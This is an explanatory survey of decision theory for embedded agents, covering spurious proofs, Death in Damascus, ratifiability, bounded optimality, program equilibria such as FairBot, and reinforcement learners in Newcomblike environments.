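So the robot keeps going left, and going right is a sign of damage only because the robot reasons this way. A causal robot does better because it holds the probability of damage fixed at 0.001, which makes going right worth $9.90 and going left $4.90. But causal decision theory (CDT) needs a model in which the act is a single variable that the robot can set. Soares and Fallenstein point out that many transistors together produce a machine's act, and some of them may overheat if an act takes more computation. It is not obvious where in such a system to intervene.

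### Keeping an agent from knowing its own act

One repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't perform some act immediately performs it. In *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a commenter applies this rule to the two bills, so that A takes the $10 if it proves that it will take the $5.

The rule blocks the spurious proof. The universe's code already implies that if A takes the $10, it gets $10. If the system also proved P, it could prove that A does not take the $10. The rule would then make A take it, and the system could prove that too, which would be a contradiction. So a consistent system doesn't prove P.

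For this protection to work, A must first search for proofs about its own act, and search far enough to cover anything its later search about payoffs might imply. The system must also be consistent, and by Gödel's theorem it can't prove its own consistency if it is. If it is inconsistent, the rule could make A do something terrible just because A has proved that it won't. Even a consistent agent has to give up some knowledge of its own future acts, and it might need that knowledge for planning.

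Random exploration works similarly. The agent occasionally takes an act it would not otherwise choose, and learns from the result. If A takes the other bill one time in a hundred, it soon learns that the $10 bill is worth $10, at an average cost of 5 cents per choice. But this works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

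Exploration can also teach the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Suppose the job pays $200 a day and there is always $500 to steal. The interviewer accepts a guard who would steal only in a rare, random lapse, so on a day when she explores she gets $700. She concludes that stealing is worth $500 more than honesty. But if she made a policy of stealing, she would not get the job at all. Exploration shows what an act is worth when the policy stays the same, and here she needs to know what a different policy would be worth. (A later section discusses learning agents in such surroundings.)

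### What would the program have done?

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are attempts to answer the original question directly, by working out what would follow if the program had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein describe an idealized version of UDT that does this with proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and picks the first policy for which it can prove "if the program chooses this policy, it gets this outcome".

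When this procedure evaluates itself, it has something like the chicken rule built in. If it could prove that it would not choose a policy, it could also prove that choosing that policy would lead to the best possible outcome, because anything follows from a false assumption. It would then choose that policy, unless it had already found another that led to the best outcome.

The procedure can still go wrong when it evaluates a different program. Suppose the policies High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the program always outputs "Low". The procedure can prove that the program never outputs "Medium", and therefore that the program would get 3 if it did. The procedure may then recommend Medium. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it also counts as an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to choose High.

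Scott Garrabrant conjectured that the length of a proof could help distinguish real consequences of an act from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where one act pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and argues that the conjecture gives the wrong consequence there.

More recent work has made the problem more precise without removing it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own acts along with everything else. As long as an agent gives every act a nonzero probability, it can condition on any of them. If it becomes certain of its act, the probabilities conditional on the other acts are no longer defined in the usual way, so the paper defines them as the limit of a sequence of beliefs that give every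 act a nonzero probability.

The answer depends on which series one uses. Suppose Maria and her copy play a prisoner's dilemma that pays each of them 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Maria has only a small doubt ε that both will cooperate.

| What Maria thinks might happen instead, with probability ε | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating |
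|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |
| Only Maria defects | 3 | 2 |

As ε shrinks to zero, Maria becomes certain in both cases that both players will cooperate, yet she should cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. Meulemans and colleagues resolve this by adding a separate set of probabilities that describes how the players' policies are related. These probabilities might come from nature, as with genetic relatives, or from a designer. They give a definite answer, but only because they add information that the agent lacked.

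The five-and-ten problem also has a learning version, in which an agent believes that any departure from its policy would be disastrous. The agent therefore never departs from the policy and never finds out that its belief is wrong.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this uncertainty to the agent's own strategy. It uses Self-AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that predicts its own later moves instead of planning them. This reasonably describes how people plan, but it doesn't explain how an agent that is already certain of its act could work out what would happen if it acted differently.

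### Death in Damascus

Causal choosers can also run into trouble when they know about their own acts, even without proofs or zero probabilities. In Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978), a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

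In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares add numbers. Suppose Maria values her life at $1,000, and going to Aleppo costs $1. Death is a perfect predictor and has already chosen a city. She survives if she is in the other one. If she thinks she will stay in Damascus with probability q, she must also think that Death will be there with probability q. The causal values are therefore

stay: 1,000 × (1 − q)

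flee: 1,000 × q − 1.

| Probability that Maria stays | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $100 | $899 |
| 0.5005 | $499.50 | $499.50 |
| 0.1 | $900 | $99 |

Leaning toward either city makes the other look better, so making up her mind changes which option is best. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, her beliefs about the forecast affect both options equally, so taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better.

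An evidential chooser doesn't have this problem. She expects to die in either city, so she stays and saves the dollar. FDT also recommends staying, because it treats Death's choice of city as depending on her decision.

The problem requires that Death not tell Maria where he is going. If he named a city and Maria went to the other, he would be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant note that nobody can accurately tell a person what she will do if she does the opposite of whatever she hears.

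Armendt (2019) observes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that deliberation can supply new information about what to do even if nothing else does. If Maria starts at q = 0.9, fleeing looks better to her, so she should become more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. If she adjusts gradually, she ends up at q = 0.5005, where neither option looks better. Joyce thinks she may then go to either city. Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what she should believe at that point, not what she should do. Levinstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because a theory of choice should guide action.

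### Ratifiable choices

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced a test for choices of this kind, which Brian Skyrms discusses in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. An option is ratifiable if it is still best once you take into account that you have settled on it. Formally, option a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

Σₛ P(s | you settle on a) · U(s, a) ≥ Σₛ P(s | you settle on a) · U(s, b).

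Both sides of the comparison use the probabilities you would have after settling on act a. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has settled on one box expects to find the million in it, but would get another $1,000 by taking both. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, while two-boxing is. Jeffrey hoped that this test would let an evidential theory deal with such cases.

Neither city is ratifiable for Maria. If she settles on Damascus, staying is worth $0 and fleeing $999. If she settles on Aleppo, fleeing is worth −$1 and staying $1,000. But suppose she can toss a mental coin that tells her to stay with probability 0.5005. Before it lands, she thinks Death is in Damascus with probability 0.5005, so staying and fleeing are each worth $499.50. Following the coin is worth

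0.5005 × $499.50 + 0.4995 × $499.50 = $499.50.

The mixed choice is ratifiable because no option is better, but it may not stay ratifiable. If the coin lands on staying and she knows that Death foresaw this, she will want to flee. If Death can predict the coin, tossing it doesn't help her. She dies in either city and spends about 50 cents on average, although the choice was worth $499.50 by her causal calculation.

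Ahmed uses a coin that Death can't predict to argue against CDT. Suppose going to Aleppo is now free, and a stranger offers to sell Maria such a coin for $1. With it, she has an even chance of surviving, worth $499 after the price. Without it, she is sure to die. But a causal chooser who compares the options at any one moment thinks that at least one of staying and fleeing is worth $500 or more, so she refuses the coin. She is right that she would have survived in the other city, but Levinstein and Soares remark that this is little comfort.

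They also describe a case where randomizing doesn't help. Maria can go to either city for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she can talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Death predicts perfectly which of the three places she will choose.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
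| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, going to either city is better than climbing Olympus, so a causal chooser never climbs. She dies in a city and gets nothing, while a climber gets $500. This is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem, but here the causal chooser also knows she will regret whichever city she picks.

Armendt replies that instability is fascinating but not a difficulty for CDT. He also considers Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case, which involves no predictor. You can improve life in your country by shooting a tyrant, which is worth 10 if you hit him and −30 if you miss. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them miss. Of those with the lesion, 80 percent shoot, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. At first, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If you settle on shooting, your probability of having the lesion rises to 2/3, and shooting is worth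 −16.7. If you settle on not shooting, that probability falls to 1/19 and shooting would be worth 7.9, so neither choice is ratifiable.

Levinstein and Soares think this story leaves out information that FDT requires. A lesion can affect which program a person runs, but it can't change the output of a fixed mathematical function. In one version of the story that fills the gap, the lesion makes some people shoot or hold back automatically, and only the rest use FDT to decide. FDT then recommends shooting, because the lesion has no influence on their decision. As in the five-and-ten problem, one has to specify whether the agent varies or only its act.

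Some philosophers have looked for theories whose advice does not change as you make up your mind. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that no plausible theory can give such stable advice and also satisfy the sure thing principle, which is due to the statistician Leonard Savage. The principle is roughly that if you would prefer an option whether or not some event happens, you should prefer it when you don't know whether the event happens.

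Requiring every choice to be ratifiable may also be too strict. Schwarz imagines that Death is right only 60 percent of the time, but that Death's sister will immediately kill anyone who remains undecided. If both cities are free, settling on either one is worth $400 to Maria, although the other would then be worth $600, and remaining undecided is worth nothing. She should apparently pick a city, even though neither is ratifiable. Schwarz thinks decision theory needs to cover such cases but is not sure what it should recommend.

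### A game that pays for disobedience

A game could also punish agents for following a particular theory, as Death's sister punishes them for a state of mind. In a footnote to *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, Barnes imagines a host who pays $1 to anyone who does not follow the orthodox theory of rationality, and nothing to anyone who does. If acting as the theory recommends counts as following it, the theory seems to recommend not following it. Barnes asks what would then count as following it.

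Suppose the player can press a left or a right button, and the theory recommends whichever pays more. If it recommends only one button, that button pays nothing and the other pays $1, so it should have recommended the other. The payoffs and the recommendation each depend on the other, so we can't work out either one first. If the theory has to recommend exactly one button, then the game is badly posed and doesn't refute the theory.

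The problem has a consistent answer if the theory can permit both buttons. Pressing either one then counts as following the theory, so neither pays anything, and indifference between them is correct. Nobody can win the dollar, so people who follow the theory do no worse than anyone else.

The host could also define disobedience using a particular program. He runs the program, sees which button it presses, and pays $1 to anyone who presses the other one. This game is well posed. If the program presses left, Maria should press right, which is also the correct choice under the orthodox theory. The program can't win, because it can't do the opposite of what it does. But someone could build such a game for any program that always gives the same output, however good it was, so losing doesn't show that the program reasons badly.

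The same footnote mentions a simpler game, in which the host gives $1 to Gauthier's followers and punches followers of the orthodox theory. Gauthier's followers do better, but Barnes thinks this is hardly a relevant criticism of the orthodox theory. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with the rule of always choosing the alphabetically first option. Its followers would do very well if a predictor rewarded exactly the people who used that rule. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unfair to reward people for how they decide, but fair to reward them for what a predictor expects them to do. By that standard, Newcomb's problem is a fair test, unlike the host's game.

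## What does the design of an agent involve beyond its policy?

Real environments routinely reward agents for how they decide, though this may be an unfair way to test decision theories. Two programs with the same policy can fare differently because of how long they take, how easily they break or who can read their code.

### The cost of a slow answer

Suppose a post office is choosing between two programs for a letter-sorting machine. Both programs read the address and pick the same bin for every letter, so they have the same policy. A sorted letter is worth 10 cents on average. One program takes 2 seconds per letter and the other takes 7. The slower program's loss depends on the kind of time pressure.

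| Time pressure | Value per letter, 2-second program | Value per letter, 7-second program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Every second costs 2 cents | 6 cents | −4 cents |
| An unsorted letter is worth nothing after 5 seconds | 10 cents | 0 cents |
| The next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds and ruins an unsorted one | 8 cents | 3 cents |

If every second costs 2 cents, the post office would do better to switch the machine off than to run the slower program.

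Two programs with the same policy give the same answers while undamaged, but they can also differ in how well they withstand damage. Suppose radiation has a 10 percent chance of corrupting any stored copy of a program's instructions, independently of the other copies. A program with one copy fails 10 percent of the time. A program that stores three copies and follows the majority fails only if radiation corrupts at least two of them, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

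### The best program for a machine

The mail sorter comes from Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They complain that artificial intelligence researchers had taken perfect rationality as their ideal. A perfectly rational agent performs the best act at every instant, given what it has observed. But working out the best act takes time, so no such agent can exist outside trivial environments. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

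Their alternative is bounded optimality. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs that can run on it, and V(p, M, E) the expected utility of running program p on M in a range of environments E. The bounded-optimal program is the one that maximizes

V(p, M, E) over all p in L.

A perfectly rational agent would instead use the best of all rules for choosing acts, even if no machine could carry it out in time. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one has the highest expected score under tournament rules, so some program meets the standard of bounded optimality, although nobody knows which.

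The best program may not be the one that gives the best answers. Russell and Subramanian describe three procedures, whose answers are worth 0.2 after 2 seconds, 0.5 after 5 seconds and 0.7 after 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds. Running one procedure alone is then worth

0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the 2-second procedure,

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the 5-second procedure,

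0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the 7-second procedure.

The 5-second procedure beats the 7-second one although its answers are worse, and no sequence of the three does better than 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian leave the optimization to the designer, who chooses a program in advance, so the program need not calculate anything about its running time. I. J. Good had proposed something like a program that works out for itself how long to think, as an ideal that takes the time and effort of deliberation into account. Russell and Subramanian object that working this out also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. Leaving the choice to the designer avoids the resulting regress.

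Limits on a machine can also change which strategy is best in a game. If two players with unlimited computing power know how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play, the only equilibrium is to defect. But Abraham Neyman showed that they can mostly cooperate in equilibrium if each is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

Wyeth put bounded optimality on the lowest rung of his ladder, with the theories of agents, but it only partly belongs there. Russell and Subramanian describe an agent by what it does at each moment, including doing nothing while it thinks. By that definition, the two mail-sorting programs behave differently, since one acts after 2 seconds and the other after 7. Two programs that perform the same acts at the same times have the same value in this theory. The machine limits which policies are available, but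 nothing in the environment responds to the program's code.

### Programs that read each other

Code matters in its own right when others can read it. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studies games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the others before it chooses an act. Take the prisoner's dilemma that Maria and her copy played (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects). Suppose both players submit this program:

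if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

Both programs cooperate. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Defecting is still the better act by 1 whatever the other program does, but a player can't change the act without changing the program, and the other program responds to that change.

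Tennenholtz proved that, in any game, similar programs can support any combination of strategies that gives each player at least the payoff that player could get if all the others tried to minimize it. Each program carries out its part of the combination if all the programs' texts match, and otherwise punishes the player whose text is different.

This kind of cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two programs defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot and compares a population of such programs to incompatible cliques at war. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, neither program ever finishes.

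Their solution is a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems consistent. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. The reasoning that led a program to take $5 instead of $10 produces cooperation here, even if the two FairBots use different programming languages.

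FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. They argue that a cold virus is in a sense cooperating with you if it could make you sicker but doesn't, yet nobody feels obliged to spread it in return. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. These are the payoffs to each program against four opponents.

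| | Exact copy | Copy with a comment added | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

FairBot's choice depends on what its opponent would do, while CliqueBot's depends on how its opponent is written. Another program, JustBot, contains a copy of FairBot's code and cooperates with an opponent if it can prove that the opponent would cooperate with FairBot. FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so the two programs have the same policy.

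Suppose FairBot and JustBot each play a program that cooperates only with opponents whose text is exactly FairBot's. FairBot can prove that this program will cooperate with it, so both cooperate and FairBot gets 2. JustBot can also prove that the program will cooperate with FairBot, so it cooperates too. But JustBot's text is not FairBot's, so the program defects and JustBot gets 0. JustBot can therefore be exploited in a way that FairBot cannot, even though the two make the same choice as each other against every opponent.

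Barasz and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the opponent is in a class of programs that includes FairBot and PrudentBot. These programs choose based only on what they can prove about how the opponent would act, so they treat two programs alike if the two provably have the same policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, get similar robustness from programs that run their opponents. Such programs can avoid waiting forever if each has a small chance of acting without running the other. How much an agent's code matters therefore depends on how its readers use it. If they use it only to work out the agent's behavior, choosing a good policy is enough.

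Barasz and colleagues describe their setup as artificial and don't expect anything like JustBot to arise naturally. The setup requires a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly very long computations. People's ability to read one another resembles it only slightly.

### An agent that its world computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) allows the world to change an agent's code and, later in the paper, to run it. In games between programs, by contrast, the players can read one another's code but can't alter it. The paper starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. It exists outside its environment and requires unlimited computing power, so a machine built to this specification would compute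 forever without acting.

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary between agent and world in stages.

| Kind of agent | What runs its code? | What can change its code? | Limit on its computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | A machine outside the world | Nothing | None |
| Self-modifying agent with limited resources | A machine outside the world | The agent | Fixed time and memory per step |
| Space-embedded agent | A machine outside the world | The agent and the world | None, unless one adds it |
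| Space-time-embedded agent | The world | The world, which includes the agent | Whatever the world allows |

A space-embedded agent proposes the next version of its own code, but the world determines what that version is. Such an agent can predict that engineers will give it new sensors or faster code, which AIXI can't do even in principle. A space-embedded agent can also die, and Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't realize that something might alter its memory or hardware.

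Once the world also does the computing, the best agent is the initial program π₁, of at most l bits, with the highest value V(π₁), where

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)].

The designer writes π₁, and πₜ is whatever the agent's part of the world contains at time t. The sum is over every possible πₜ. ρ is the probability that the world produces πₜ, given what came before. u is the utility of the history so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. Without the limit l, the best initial program might be infinitely long.

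The formula contains no acts or observations, because both are just changes to bits in the world, and so it contains no policy. The only thing anyone chooses is π₁, and Orseau and Ring accept that after that choice the agent's "choices" are the world's computations. They add that the programmers are part of the world too.

They illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their eight neighbors. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterward. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy it. Suppose the weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that the heart survives each step with probability s. The design's value is then

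s/2 + s²/4 + s³/8 + … = s / (2 − s),

which is about 0.82 if s is 0.9 and 0.33 if s is 0.5. To survive, the agent may have to detect gliders and avoid them, but the formula rewards this only because it protects the heart. A thick wall would score just as well if it worked.

### Is a general theory of agents possible?

Orseau and Ring's formula defines the best agent to build in general terms, but gives little help in finding it. The answer depends on ρ, which describes how the universe works, and they admit that we know very little about it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the framework has no formula for estimating ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) think the framework may capture every problem that arises from an agent being part of the world,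 but that it makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence.

Elsewhere, Wyeth doubts that there is a general solution to the problem of what to build. The best thing to build depends on the details of the universe and need not be intelligent. It may be a boat if a flood is coming. The best pattern of cells in the Game of Life would probably look nothing like the best robot on Earth. Wyeth also says that the theory has not led to practical algorithms. Evolving agents in a physics simulator comes fairly close, but the simulator never quite matches the real world.

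Even in principle, no agent can be best in every environment. For any agent, Orseau and Ring can describe an environment that reads the agent's code and gives it no reward, while giving every other agent the maximum. A theory therefore has to specify which environments matter. Bounded optimality does this by starting with a particular machine and range of environments, but its answers then hold only for those.

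Wyeth also thinks a theory of agents has little to offer people, because they can't rewrite their own brains. They might learn from it not to drop an anvil on their heads, but they already know that. Wyeth's claim is slightly too strong, since people can change themselves in cruder ways. Maria can sleep before making a hard decision, leave herself a note, or have a program decide for her. Each of these changes what makes the choice, though she hardly needs a general theory of agents to see the benefit.

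The argument for pursuing such a theory is that agents are not separate from the world, as is usually assumed. *Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei affects the game only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy has no fixed list of inputs and outputs. She is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI lets them understand how an agent like Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

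Wyeth agrees that any agent we build will be part of its world, but he would start with a theory of acts and correct it where its assumptions fail. This seems sensible for a mail sorter, which rarely has to reason about itself. It is riskier for a system that can modify its own code or that meets many copies of itself, because the failures are then harder to treat as exceptions. Neither side has shown that a useful general theory exists, and the examples of the boat and the hostile environments suggest that such a theory would have to assume a lot about the world.

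Researchers, including Wyeth himself, have made formal progress on parts of the problem since 2025. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own acts in the same way as its observations. They show that if an adversary picked its acts, it might never become reliably confident about an environment that repeats each act back to it. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this and allows it to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. It is still unknown whether the agent would ever choose the acts that cause this failure itself.

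Meulemans and colleagues show that when several of their self-predicting agents interact, and each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, the agents' predictions become accurate and they approach an equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs. An agent can believe that similar agents act alike, so two copies can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without reading each other's code. Agents that favor simple hypotheses have some reason to expect other agents to be similar to them, since a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents. But the framework does not cover agents that modify themselves or are modified by the world.

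Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, return to agents that are computed by the world they inhabit, as in the Game of Life. Such an agent has finite capacity, so it can't produce every behavior. They also prove that if the rest of the world can affect the agent's internal state only through the agent's inputs, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in an environment it only partly observes. Its physical makeup can then be safely ignored. Radiation that altered the agent's memory directly would break this condition.

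## What do learning systems choose when the environment responds to their policy?

Few software agents contain an explicit decision theory. In reinforcement learning, a program tries acts, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the acts that have brought the highest rewards. Whether it ends up with the best policy depends on what it scores, and standard methods score acts.

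### Scoring acts

A value-based learner stores an estimate for each act in each situation, namely the total reward it can expect from then on if it performs that act. After each attempt it moves the estimate part of the way toward the latest result:

new estimate = (1 − c) × old estimate + c × latest result,

where c is between 0 and 1. Usually it performs the act with the highest estimate, but it has to explore as well. An "ε-greedy" learner performs the top act with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another at random. A "softmax" learner gives every act some probability, with more for higher estimates, and favors the top act more strongly as time goes on.

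This works well if rewards depend only on the situation and the act. The stored estimates don't account for the possibility that an act earned a high reward because of the learner's policy at the time.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, illustrate the problem with driverless cars. Suppose that, as a trial, a company picks a careful or an aggressive driving style for its car at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat the car the same every day, and careful driving probably comes out ahead. The company then puts a fleet of careful cars on the road. Other drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting in front of them. Careful driving now takes more time and prevents fewer accidents than it did in the trial, because the trial tested it as an act on a given day, not as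 a policy that other drivers could learn and respond to.

### What a value-based learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues start from the usual model of reinforcement learning, with its situations, acts and rewards, and let the rewards and the next situation depend directly on the policy too. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are then

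one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Let p be the probability that the learner takes only one box. Taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one, whatever p is, but the policy's average reward is 10 if p is 1 and only 5 if p is 0. A learner that starts with p = 0.9 gets 9.5 on average. It learns that taking both boxes yields more and takes both more often, so its average reward falls toward 5, even though its estimates rank the two acts correctly throughout.

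Bell and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one whose acts are still best given that the learner has that policy. The learner must almost always perform its top-rated act in the long run, and its estimates must become accurate for whatever policy it converges to. If some other act were better, accurate estimates would eventually reveal this and the learner would switch. A learner that stops exploring can settle on one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but only because it has no accurate estimate for taking both boxes.

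They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds to the policy without sudden jumps, though it need not be a good one. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent with the same policy, and its reward is 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so is always choosing B, and so is choosing A a third of the time, which gives an average reward of only 2/3.

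The result for Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor forecasts. Bell and colleagues note that if it forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomize unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one. With 90 percent accuracy, one-boxing would pay 9 on average and two-boxing 6, so the same learner would take one box. Value-based learning is therefore neither causal nor evidential in itself. It gives the causal answer if the forecast doesn't respond to individual exploratory acts, because exploration then works like a randomized experiment, and the evidential answer if the forecast matches even those acts.

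### Learners that never settle

In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, and Death chooses a city with the same probabilities as the learner. A policy of staying with probability q is therefore worth 20q(1 − q). The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 5. An ε-greedy learner can't adopt it, because one city is always its top choice. With ε = 0.01 it earns about 0.2 a day. It may change cities often enough to spend half its days in each, but this doesn't help, because Death responds to the learner's current policy and not to its long-run average.

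A softmax learner can do better. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their exploration slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts where the only ratifiable policy is to mix the acts evenly. A softmax learner that gets close to this policy moves away again, and they proved that it almost surely never converges.

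Failing to converge doesn't always make a learner worse off. Bell and colleagues also simulated a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner. The only ratifiable policy is again to mix evenly. This averages −3 a round, worse than any other policy, whereas always playing rock draws every round. The ε-greedy learners in the simulations kept switching moves, but stayed with each move for longer and longer. With ε = 0.01, they lost only about 0.09 a round on average.

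### Comparing policies by trying them

One remedy Bell and colleagues mention is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of acts. Researchers have since built a field around environments that react to policies. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines two goals for a learner. A policy is "performatively optimal" if it earns the most when each policy is judged in the environment it brings about. It is "performatively stable" if no other policy would earn more with its environment held fixed. In the Newcomb problem above, one-boxing is performatively optimal and two-boxing is performatively stable.

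The usual way to find a stable policy is to deploy one, see how the environment responds, work out the best policy for that environment, deploy that, and repeat. Chen and Huang (2025) say in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work in the field aimed only at stable policies. Their algorithm looks for the optimal one by trying slightly different policies and comparing what each earns after the environment has responded. In the Newcomb problem, for example, p = 0.5 earns 7.5 and p = 0.6 earns 8, so this comparison favors more one-boxing. Their guarantee holds only if the environment responds smoothly and every situation keeps coming up. It also requires a bonus for randomizing that is large compared with the environment's response, so the learner optimizes reward plus bonus.

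Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the learner draw a policy at random before each episode. He proves that the learner can then reach a weak, "local" form of stability however abruptly the environment responds, but that the stronger form is sometimes impossible. His definitions still compare each alternative with the deployed policy in the environment that the deployed policy produced. In Newcomb's problem, that comparison still favors taking both boxes.

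When other agents are learning too, the environment may have no fixed response to a learner's policy for the learner to measure. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the learner's stored experience comes from policies the other agents no longer follow, so the values it learns are not those of any fixed game.

### Scoring policies by their worst case

Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over the hypotheses, but an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some of these probabilities open. It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward under any hypothesis it still considers possible, then picks the policy with the highest score.

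Such an agent also keeps counting outcomes that its observations have ruled out. Suppose a fair coin would have brought it 6 on heads, but the coin lands tails. The agent still includes 0.5 × 6 = 3 in its later calculations so that they stay consistent with its original plan. An updateless chooser similarly keeps counting the side that didn't come up.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy R reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2R − 1) + (1 − R). The policy is therefore worth

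10 × [p(2R − 1) + 1 − R] + (1 − p),

which increases with p if R is above 0.55.

| Predictor's accuracy R | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

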